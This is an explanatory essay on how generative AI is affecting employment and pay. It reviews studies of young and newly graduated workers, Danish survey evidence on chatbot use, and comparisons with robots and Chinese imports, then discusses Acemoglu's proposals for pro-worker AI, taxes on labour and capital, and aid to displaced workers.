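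In *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rated each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates used to take, then followed employment and earnings after graduation. For new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Both results can be right, because an average over all graduates hides losses in a few majors, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. Such graduates would resemble the many factory workers who found other work at lower pay. The earnings result is the clearest sign so far that AI may affect pay, although the payroll study found no such pattern in the base pay of new hires. The two findings are consistent if pay within each job has held steady and graduates are getting lower-paying jobs.

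### What happened to people who used AI

Exposure measures show who could be affected but not who uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers directly. Their latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

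They found no effect on pay or hours, on average or in any of the 11 occupations. Their estimates rule out average effects above 2%. The 2025 version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects above 1%, so the revised estimates are slightly less certain, but the conclusion is the same.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause, but it has two weaknesses. About 40% of workers at workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training had used chatbots, so many in the comparison group were using AI too. Also, if firms that adopt AI take customers from rivals, the rivals may cut jobs, as French manufacturers did when competitors bought robots. In the United States, Seyed Hosseini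 Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found slower hiring of junior staff at firms that adopted AI. They inferred adoption from job adverts, which Humlum and Vestergaard consider an uncertain guide to actual use.

The Danish survey found some of the new tasks that Acemoglu's theory depends on. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new work because of it, such as checking its output or fitting it into existing procedures, compared with 8% at other workplaces. The survey does not show whether this work will last. Firms may need fewer people to check AI as it improves.

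| Study | Latest version | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | August 2026 | Young Americans in more and less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall in employment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | March 2026 | Danish chatbot users and non-users | No effect on pay or hours; average effects above 2% ruled out |
| Yale Budget Lab | October 2026 | American occupations with more and less AI use | No link with employment or unemployment |
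| Kaymak | November 2026 | American workers in more and less exposed jobs | Larger rise in unemployment, through slower job-finding |
| Fairlie and Wu | September 2026 | New American graduates and other groups | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Orr and colleagues | September 2026 | Graduates of more and less exposed majors | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |

### Wide use, but not deep

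In a Gallup poll from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Workers use AI much more when their employers promote it. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one and 28% used one daily, compared with 7% daily where the employer did nothing.

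The productivity gains are harder to find. The 2025 version of the Danish study put the average saving at about 3% of users' time. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that generative AI saved American users 5.4% of their working hours in late 2024, or 1.4% of all workers' hours. People may overestimate the time they save, and they don't always use it to produce more. American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures swing widely for many reasons.

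Gains this small could go undetected in pay data even if AI works well. If a chatbot saves 3% of a worker's time and the employer passes on a third of the benefit, pay rises by 1%, which is too little for the Danish study to detect. Job losses could also be too small to detect. If firms that use AI thoroughly need 10% fewer people but employ only a tenth of the workforce, total employment falls by 1%, well within the normal variation from year to year. The absence of a measured effect so far therefore rules out large average losses at the present level of use, but it does not show what would happen if most firms used AI as thoroughly as the leading ones.

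Low adoption also weakens the case that AI caused the fall in young people's employment. The gap began to widen in 2023, when few firms had done more than experiment with AI. Some employers may have delayed hiring because they expected AI to improve, but other causes probably explain much of the early gap. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone, so they are evidence about chatbots, not about the systems firms are now buying.

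### Programmers, call centres and translators

AI is most capable in software, and employment fell most steeply there. By July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, according to the first version of the payroll study. But technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and from 2022 an American tax rule raised the cost of employing developers by making firms spread the deduction for software development over several years. Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in July 2025, yet the broader gap between young workers exposed to AI and other young workers has continued to grow. That gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, so the software industry's troubles do not explain it.

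The type of software work seems to matter. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the number of Americans employed as computer programmers, who mainly write code to other people's specifications, had fallen by more than a quarter in two years. The number of software developers, who also design the programs, had barely changed. Some of the difference may come from new job titles, but the pattern fits the idea that AI first takes over work that someone else has already defined.

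Young people's employment has also fallen in customer service, even though an AI assistant raised beginners' output by about a third in the experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. That gain should make beginners more attractive to hire, but it also lets a call centre handle the same number of calls with fewer agents, and cheaper support does not make customers call much more often. The experience of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is close to what Acemoglu calls so-so automation. Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again.

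Translators may have lost more than either group, but they are the hardest to track because many are freelancers, who do not appear on payrolls and lose orders rather than jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%. Another study in the report found that writers' monthly earnings on one online platform were down 5.2% after four months.

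The decline in translation started earlier. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the US by how much they used Google Translate, and estimated that machine translation had prevented about 28,000 translation jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023. The occupation kept growing for much of that time, so the effect was hard to see in its total employment.

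Radiologists, by contrast, are in short supply, even though American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. As Chicago Booth Review points out, reading scans is only part of their work, and an ageing population needs more radiology.

### Robots and imports at the same stage

Four years after the start of either earlier episode, an analyst would have had a poor idea of its eventual effects.

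| | Start | Four years later | First influential estimate of job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | About 1993 | US factory jobs up by more than half a million | 2017, using data to 2007 |
| Chinese imports | China joins the World Trade Organization, December 2001 | US factory jobs down by about 1.5 million | 2013, using data to 2007 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Total employment up; fewer young people in exposed jobs | August 2025, using data to July 2025 |

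The starting dates are partly arbitrary, since robots had been in car plants for decades and Chinese exports were growing fast before 2001. In 1997 the economy was adding factory jobs, so an analyst would have found it hard to argue that robots were destroying them. Even now, the estimated loss of 400,000 jobs is too small to stand out in national totals, and economists found it only by comparing local areas.

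In 2005 economists could see that factory jobs had been lost, but the cause was still unclear. Many blamed the 2001 recession and rising productivity. But by 2002 Andrew Bernard, Bradford Jensen and Peter Schott had already shown that American factories facing more competition from low-wage countries grew more slowly and closed more often. They studied individual plants, and few people drew conclusions from their research about whole towns. The payroll study of young workers may be a similar early sign, but the evidence that AI is the cause is weaker than the evidence was for imports.

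Office computers and the internet also left total employment intact after four years, and they never caused mass unemployment, so the precedents do not imply that large losses from AI are coming. But they do mean that good national figures in 2026 are of little use for predicting 2036, particularly if firms have only begun to reorganise around AI.

Researchers can at least see changes in employment sooner this time. Autor, Dorn and Hanson relied heavily on censuses taken ten years apart, whereas the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks employment each month by age and exposure to AI.

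## Can AI be steered towards raising the value of workers' skills?

Governments can probably make AI somewhat more useful to workers, mainly through taxes and what public hospitals and schools buy. Nobody has shown that governments can change its overall direction. AI helps many people with their work, and beginners often gain the most, but their progress can lower experts' pay.

### Five kinds of technology

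In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise is the know-how to do particular tasks, and it earns high pay only if it is useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn a guard's job in a few days.

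The paper sorts technologies into five kinds, with examples mostly from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting (speeds up workers' existing tasks) | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting (improves an existing machine) | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
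| Automation | A robot that installs cables | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling (lets less expert workers do experts' tasks) | A finger clip that reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down |
| New tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialised installers | Up | Up |

Based on the task model, Acemoglu and colleagues call only the creation of new tasks unambiguously pro-worker. In practice, technologies that create new tasks can still hurt some workers. Fibre-optic networks, for example, also took work from people who maintained copper telephone lines.

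AI can raise or lower the value of the same worker's skills, depending on the tool. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI systems for America's 161,000 aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000. The first tells an untrained person which part to inspect and which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. The second suggests tests to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork, which makes harder repairs possible but also helps junior mechanics compete with senior ones. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases may be rare.

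Their real examples are less conclusive. Engineers at the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time they spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on their wages. Almost 80% of American patent examiners had used AI search tools by June 2024, but the tools raise the value of their expertise only if they help them examine patents better and not just faster. Another example, an AI aid that would suggest lesson plans for groups of pupils, does not exist yet. The clearest result comes from a Chinese food-delivery platform, where couriers with impaired hearing got worse reviews because they had to phone customers. A tool that converts speech to text and back closed the gap in reviews.

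### When beginners catch up

Larger field studies confirm that AI can make people better at their jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which Acemoglu used in his forecast, followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as a software company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, and it suggested replies during chats. The least experienced agents solved about 30% more problems an hour, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

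Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. They also seem to have learned from it, because they kept part of their improvement when the system went down. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and new agents were less likely to quit.

Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial of an AI aid for online tutors. Pupils whose tutors had the aid were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and nine points more likely if the tutor had previously received low ratings.

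AI does not always help beginners most. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and found no average effect on business performance. Businesses that were already strong did about 15% better with the adviser, while weak ones did about 8% worse. A support agent can copy a suggested reply, but a shopkeeper has to judge which advice suits the shop, which takes some of the skill that struggling owners lack.

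People and AI also work together least well on tasks that require judgement. A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatoq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in making decisions, and teams did better at creating things such as text and images. The losses in decision-making are a problem for Acemoglu and colleagues, who expect AI to be most valuable as an adviser on difficult decisions. They cite the study as a reason to fund research into better designs. But if AI decides better alone than with a person, an employer has good reason to remove the person.

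Even where AI helps beginners, it can hurt experts by making their skill less scarce. Suppose 100 experts each solve four problems an hour and 100 beginners each solve two, at $10 a problem. Experts earn $40 an hour and beginners $20. AI then raises beginners to three problems an hour and does nothing for experts. The total rises from 600 to 700 problems an hour, and if customers spend the same amount in total, the price of each falls to $8.57. Beginners now earn $25.70 an hour, but experts earn only $34.30, a 14% pay cut for the same work. Experts would keep their pay only if customers wanted all the extra help at the old price.

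The customer-support study could not test this, because one company's agents are too few to affect the market wage. American taxi driving is a better guide, because navigation and ride-hailing apps brought in an influx of new drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that drivers' average annual earnings fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. Some of the fall may reflect shorter hours. Many of the new drivers presumably preferred driving to their other options, so the change could still have benefited workers as a whole.

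### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms might automate jobs instead of buying tools that help workers, even if those tools would raise productivity. Managers can profit by automating jobs that pay a wage premium, even when this is wasteful for the economy, and may want to depend less on a union. AI also makes surveillance cheap, and a firm that can watch its staff constantly has less need to motivate them with good pay. The call-centre company Teleperformance has used AI to analyse video from employees' homes in Colombia and report those who seem idle.

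Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. They sell what they think customers want, which is often lower costs. The largest already know how to make and market automation software, and start-ups build products that those companies might buy, so earlier choices shape later ones, which economists call path dependence. Many AI researchers also aim for AGI rather than tools that assist people. In his July essay, translated by 虎嗅网, Acemoglu adds that technology leaders underrate human skills.

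Only the claim about wage premiums has good evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms neglect pro-worker AI, but they call this an informal assessment and concede that such tools may simply be less profitable. They also state their view more confidently in the version published by Brookings, where they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, than in the National Bureau of Economic Research abstract, where they write that these failures "may lead to" it.

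Data on AI use give their view some support. In Anthropic's first report on Claude, in early 2025, 57% of conversations involved helping a person with a task and 43% involved doing the task for them. Among companies that built Claude into their own software, 77% of uses were automation, according to a report that September. Individuals seem to use AI as an aid more often than companies do. That could reflect a market failure, but companies may also build such software mainly for tasks that need no human help.

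Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that AI is better suited to assisting workers than to automating their work, because an aid can be useful even if it makes mistakes, while an automatic system must be almost perfect. This is persuasive for surgery but less so where mistakes are easy to find and correct, as in much programming, where AI agents have advanced quickly since the paper came out in February.

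### Taxes on workers and machines

The tax proposal has the most research behind it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that American taxes on labour were between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

Taxing labour more heavily than machines can lead firms to automate even when a person could do the work at a lower cost to the economy. Suppose a worker would do a job for $75 after tax, while a machine's owner would need $80 after tax to provide the machine. If tax takes 25.5% of what the employer pays for labour and 5% of what it pays for the machine, the employer pays $100.70 for the worker or $84.20 for the machine. Automating saves the employer $16.50, although the machine costs the economy $5 more.

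In their model, the best policy would cut the tax on labour to about 18% and raise the tax on capital to about 27%. Employment would rise by 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. This large gain in jobs depends on how investors respond. If capital is plentiful at a constant cost, as in the more optimistic version of the task model, a higher tax reduces investment and workers bear much of the loss.

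Research on actual tax breaks is less favourable to the proposal. Mark Curtis and colleagues (2021) studied American factories that benefited from faster tax deductions for equipment. Those factories bought more machines but also hired more people, mostly production workers, and average pay did not rise. Some of this hiring may have been offset by job losses at competitors, as with the French firms that bought robots. Even so, the typical factory did not replace its workers when equipment became cheaper, perhaps because most equipment does not automate anything. A tax on all equipment would therefore discourage useful tools along with automation.

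The tax gap narrowed after 2022 but has since widened. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, and that break began to shrink in 2023. In July 2025 Congress restored it permanently and let firms deduct domestic research and software development immediately too. It did not change payroll taxes. The tax rate on equipment and software is probably close to the 5% estimated for the years after 2017.

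Depreciation rules matter less to a firm that rents AI by the month, because it can deduct the fee immediately, just as it deducts wages. But wages are also subject to payroll and income tax, so cutting payroll tax would do more to make workers competitive with rented AI than changing depreciation rules would, though the government would have to replace the revenue.

### Hospitals, schools and the other proposals

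Acemoglu and colleagues make eight other proposals. The most practical is to use public spending on health care and education to favour AI that helps nurses and teachers do more. Officials could do this because government insurance programmes pay 43% of America's health costs, and the public pays 92% of the cost of its schools. A 2009 law set a precedent by paying hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalising those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade.

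That precedent is also a warning, because officials succeeded in spreading a technology that gave many doctors more clerical work. Christine Sinsky and colleagues found in 2016 that American doctors spent almost two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Trials such as the one with online tutors offer a better way to choose tools, because a school can check whether pupils learn more before it buys one.

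Three proposals would build up the government's own abilities by having it hire AI experts, direct research grants towards tools that work well with people, and offer prizes to get developers to compete. Federal agencies spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. This is little compared with private investment, but enough to pay for many trials that no company would fund.

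Stricter competition law might help start-ups whose products do not suit the largest companies, but it would not necessarily favour workers, since start-ups can sell automation too. In his July essay, Acemoglu also proposes a tax on digital advertising, subsidies for demonstration projects and a market for high-quality data.

The data market is related to a proposal to protect workers' expertise from unpaid use in training AI. The support agents whose chats were used to train the AI assistant gained little from it and received no extra pay for their contribution. Paying them would be fair, but it might not protect their jobs, because a company that has bought enough examples no longer needs the people who supplied them.

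Acemoglu and colleagues would also loosen licensing rules so that nurses, for example, could use AI to do some of a doctor's tasks. This would help less expert workers but somewhat disadvantage doctors, and it poses a risk to patients. David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that nurse practitioners in American veterans' emergency departments used more resources than doctors and got worse results. AI might narrow that difference, but regulators should want evidence that it does.

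The remaining proposal is to give workers a say in how employers use AI. Hollywood's writers won that by striking in 2023. Their contract lets them use AI if the studio agrees, but studios cannot force them to. Writers had welcomed word processors, which saved time without replacing their skill at telling stories. A union can distinguish tools that save time from tools that replace skill more easily for one job than a government can for all of them. Seats on company boards may achieve less. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that German companies with worker representatives on their boards invested more but paid about the same.

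### Can anyone know which way to steer?

In July, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called *We Must Act Now*, and almost 2,000 people had signed within days (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The statement calls for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans". Acemoglu helped revise it and said this passage was his main reason for signing.

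In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) repeats his objection that inventors cannot foresee how businesses will use their inventions. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wrongly predicted the end of radiologists. Smith concludes that a panel of experts trying to steer AI would hand out rewards and punishments almost at random.

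Acemoglu does not want such a panel. When Cowen asked him that same week on Conversations with Tyler whether a regulator would have to approve each company's uses of AI, he answered "Absolutely not". He wants to start by changing the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a "supporting role". In *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), published in *Nature* in August, he calls for tools that amplify human expertise instead of a race to replace people.

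This answers Smith's fear of central control but weakens the plan. A company that keeps its staff out of principle will lose customers if a rival automates and charges less. Changed aspirations can affect what researchers work on, but they cannot protect such a company for long. Taxes can protect it, because they change costs for every domestic competitor at once. Equal taxes on labour and capital also don't require anyone to predict what an invention will do, so Smith's objection to them is weak, though it remains strong against subsidies for particular technologies.

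Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, finds a contradiction in the definition of "pro-worker" AI. Expanding what workers can do makes expertise more common, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. He points out that schools also reduce differences in expertise, and nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers because scribes lost their advantage. He is right that a technology can fail Acemoglu and colleagues' test and still be good for most workers. They accept this, but that makes "pro-worker" a misleading name for a category that excludes such technologies.

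Gans also complains that the three economists list policies they already favoured, without clearly linking them to a market failure. This criticism is fair for the proposals on government expertise and prizes, but not for the tax proposal, which addresses a distortion that economists can measure.

Two examples from the paper show how hard it is to classify a tool. An AI assistant developed with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon's Flex app directs and monitors delivery drivers, and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is similar and that the difference lies in what the employer intends. They do not know which use will be more profitable. A subsidy for the cleaners' assistant could therefore end up paying for closer surveillance of workers.

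That makes workers' bargaining power as important as the design of the software. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu's concern for the working class but calls his proposals "all too vague". *The Economist*, from the opposite political side, had also called them unspecific. The paper does support unions and a say for workers, but only in one paragraph, and it does not explain how workers without a union would get either.

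In his October exchange with Gans, Acemoglu argued that the interests of AI's leaders differ from those of American workers. Gans agreed that people in AI companies choose their systems' goals, which supports the idea that AI's direction is a choice. Acemoglu favours safety limits, which serve a different purpose from the workplace regulator he rejects. Gans thinks these limits would have ruled out his own start-up's teaching assistant. They could also block the experiments that reveal which tools help workers.

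### Helping workers directly

Governments could instead leave the technology alone and help the people it harms. A reply to Acemoglu in Boston Review raises the possibility that redistribution might be more realistic than redirecting AI if, say, 15% or 20% of people lost their work. American aid to workers displaced by trade has worked better than its reputation suggests, but it reached few of them.

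Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to imports. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in 2013 that where Chinese imports grew by $1,000 more per worker, government benefits rose by about $58 per resident, of which these payments made up 23 cents. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent time in training.

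Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable result in 2018. He relied on some government investigators approving claims more readily than others, which meant that chance partly determined who got help. This makes the comparison fairer, because people who seek retraining may have worse prospects to begin with. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end they were no longer earning more each year. The programme stopped accepting newly displaced workers in July 2022.

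Applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Proving that AI was the cause would be even harder, so help for displaced office workers would need to be available whatever the reason for their job loss. The type of training matters too. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found in 2022 that programmes that prepare people for particular industries, with employers' involvement, raised earnings by more than a tenth in several randomised trials. These programmes select their applicants carefully, so they might help other workers less.

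Wage insurance covers part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. The American trade programme offered it to workers over 50 who earned less than $50,000 in their new job. It paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, so a clerk who went from $45,000 to $35,000 would get $5,000 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the scheme paid for itself. Acemoglu and Autor discussed wage insurance on Jon Stewart's programme in April, according to The Singju Post (2026), so they evidently see it as compatible with pro-worker AI. It would not help graduates who cannot find a first job, the group in which AI's effects are most visible so far.

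None of these schemes would help much if AI moved a large part of national income to the owners of capital, but wider ownership of capital would. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, income from capital rises from 40% to about 73% of what the economy would have produced without AI. A public fund that owned a tenth of all capital would then receive about 7% of that output, before paying to replace worn-out equipment, and could share it equally among citizens.

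Acquiring the fund's assets would be difficult. A government that bought AI companies' shares today would pay a price that already reflects the profits investors expect, so it would make an unusual gain only if AI turned out to be more profitable than that. It could take shares as a tax instead, but existing owners would resist that as they would any other tax on capital.
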